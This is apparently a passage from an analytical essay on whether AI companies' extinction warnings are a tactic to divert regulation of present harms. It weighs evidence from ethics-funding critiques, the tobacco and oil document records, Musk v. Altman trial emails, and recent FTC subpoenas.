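The published case against extinction warnings includes no private admission as direct as this one. The admission is close to a smoking gun for the claim that ethics initiatives ended up serving the companies. It is much weaker evidence of what the initiatives' founders wanted, because both men said their original intentions had been better. Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more substantive and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". The charge also does poorly on a hoop test in the California case. Ochigame points out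 that none of the major firms in the Partnership sold software for pretrial decisions, so they had little money at stake in that bill, though they may have cared about the precedent.

Cynthia Dwork, who led a 2012 paper that helped start research on algorithmic fairness, worked at Microsoft and had long been troubled by discriminatory advertising. She recalled that managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes that her intentions were honest even though the company captured her ideas. Critics could likewise accept that many safety researchers are honest and still argue that companies have captured their ideas.

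The article is less careful about the field as a whole, claiming that a corporate lobby "conjured" it. Ochigame acknowledges that some papers came earlier and that some of the research is useful and nuanced. The evidence for the broader charge is largely about funding. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the fairness conference that became FAccT, and the AI Now Institute received some of its early funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. If such funding proved a plan to avoid regulation, it would also implicate many of the people who now accuse safety researchers of serving the industry. Yet AI Now has campaigned for binding laws that its early funders disliked. By the same loose standard, a reader could suspect Ochigame's article, which discloses that Pierre Omidyar funds The Intercept and that his network helped pay for the ethics projects the article criticises.

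*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection on the subject, reprinted the article, so the charge has had a serious academic audience. An ethics researcher who considers the charge unfair to colleagues can reasonably argue that researchers can be independent of their funders and that a company can exploit honest work. Both arguments apply equally to people who study extinction risk.

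### Tobacco and oil

Motives can sometimes be proved. In 1954 American cigarette companies advertised in hundreds of newspapers that they believed their products were not injurious to health. Some of their own scientists soon privately accepted the link with cancer. An internal Brown & Williamson document from 1969 contained the line "doubt is our product". Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of files, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had deceived the public for decades. The case was strong because the files recorded what executives knew, what they told the public and what they hoped to gain from the difference.

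The record on oil is similar but less complete. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the company later spent years stressing the uncertainty. In 1998 a working group at the American Petroleum Institute, which included an Exxon lobbyist, drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The plan's purpose is explicit, but the document doesn't show how much of the plan the companies carried out. Revealing documents also don't guarantee a win in court. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that ExxonMobil had misled investors about the costs of climate regulation, though that was a narrower question than whether it had misled the public.

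Tobacco and oil companies denied dangers that they privately accepted, whereas critics accuse AI companies of publicizing one. Incriminating documents from AI companies would therefore show either executives dismissing the risk of extinction in private while warning Congress about it, or executives who believed in the danger discussing how to use it against a bill on discrimination or surveillance. Either would support the claim about motives, but only the first would show that the warnings were insincere.

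AI companies could also have files like the tobacco industry's, in which staff describe risks that the company plays down in public. Such files would support the safety advocates' case for outside testing.

### What AI companies' documents have shown

The largest release so far came from *Musk v. Altman*. The trial ran from late April 2026 to 18 May, when the jury unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. A trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) said this left unanswered the central question of how far a nonprofit can restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. That question is separate from whether warnings of extinction served to divert regulation.

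In the emails, the founders do express fear of AI privately, as we would expect if they were sincere. In May 2015 Altman also told Musk that the planned laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he mentioned that he was preparing a letter about regulation and offered to leave Musk's name off it. OpenAI's later lobbying in Europe doesn't match that promise, but the emails make it less likely that support for regulation was just a public pose.

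Much of the private fear was about people rather than machines. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they thought either Hassabis or Musk could become the dictator. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, also distrusts the executives, though they issue warnings similar to his organisation's. He concluded from the trial that their motive was power rather than love of humanity. The exhibits partly support him, but a founder who wanted to stop a rival from controlling AI also had a reason to seek power himself.

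The exhibits described from the trial's opening days include no plan to use talk of extinction against laws on present harms, but this is only weak evidence that no such plan exists. The lawyers were looking for documents about money and the company's structure, and many of the emails date from 2015 to 2018, before Congress or the states had done much about AI. The parties had also chosen some of what the public saw. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that OpenAI had published the exchange with Sutskever and Brockman to show its side. Historians of tobacco, by contrast, could search whole archives for documents that neither side had picked.

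Bloomberg Law reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give plaintiffs in copyright suits the depositions of Altman, Brockman and others from the case, because the testimony might show inconsistency about whether OpenAI's use of copyrighted works was commercial. That evidence again concerns profit, not whether safety advocacy was meant to divert regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission could learn more. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC also demanded marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. The day before the FTC acted, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and that lawsuit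 may bring out more documents.

With a company's marketing materials and internal safety records, investigators could check whether its publicity exaggerated or hid the danger that staff privately saw in a model. Outsiders can't make that comparison now. To show diversion, though, investigators would also need messages between executives and lobbyists from the weeks before a vote on present harms, and a consumer protection inquiry may never ask for those. Companies' answers to the FTC also normally stay confidential unless the agency brings a case.

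The same standard applies to advocacy groups. An email in which a donor told a safety group to let a discrimination clause fail would be near-conclusive evidence of deliberate displacement. OpenAI asked for Encode's private messages with California legislators, but according to thezvi, Encode objected and OpenAI never replied, so outsiders don't know what is in them.

Critics and defenders could also learn more from companies' public conduct if they wrote down their predictions in advance. Suppose a member of Congress proposes amending the FRONTIER Act to require bias testing. A company that uses warnings of catastrophe to avoid such rules would probably lobby against the amendment by arguing that it distracts from greater dangers. A company that merely dislikes the expense would probably complain about the expense, and one that thinks both problems are serious might accept the amendment.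 The company's response wouldn't prove its motive, but if the two sides had made conflicting predictions, at least one would have to admit that its prediction had failed.
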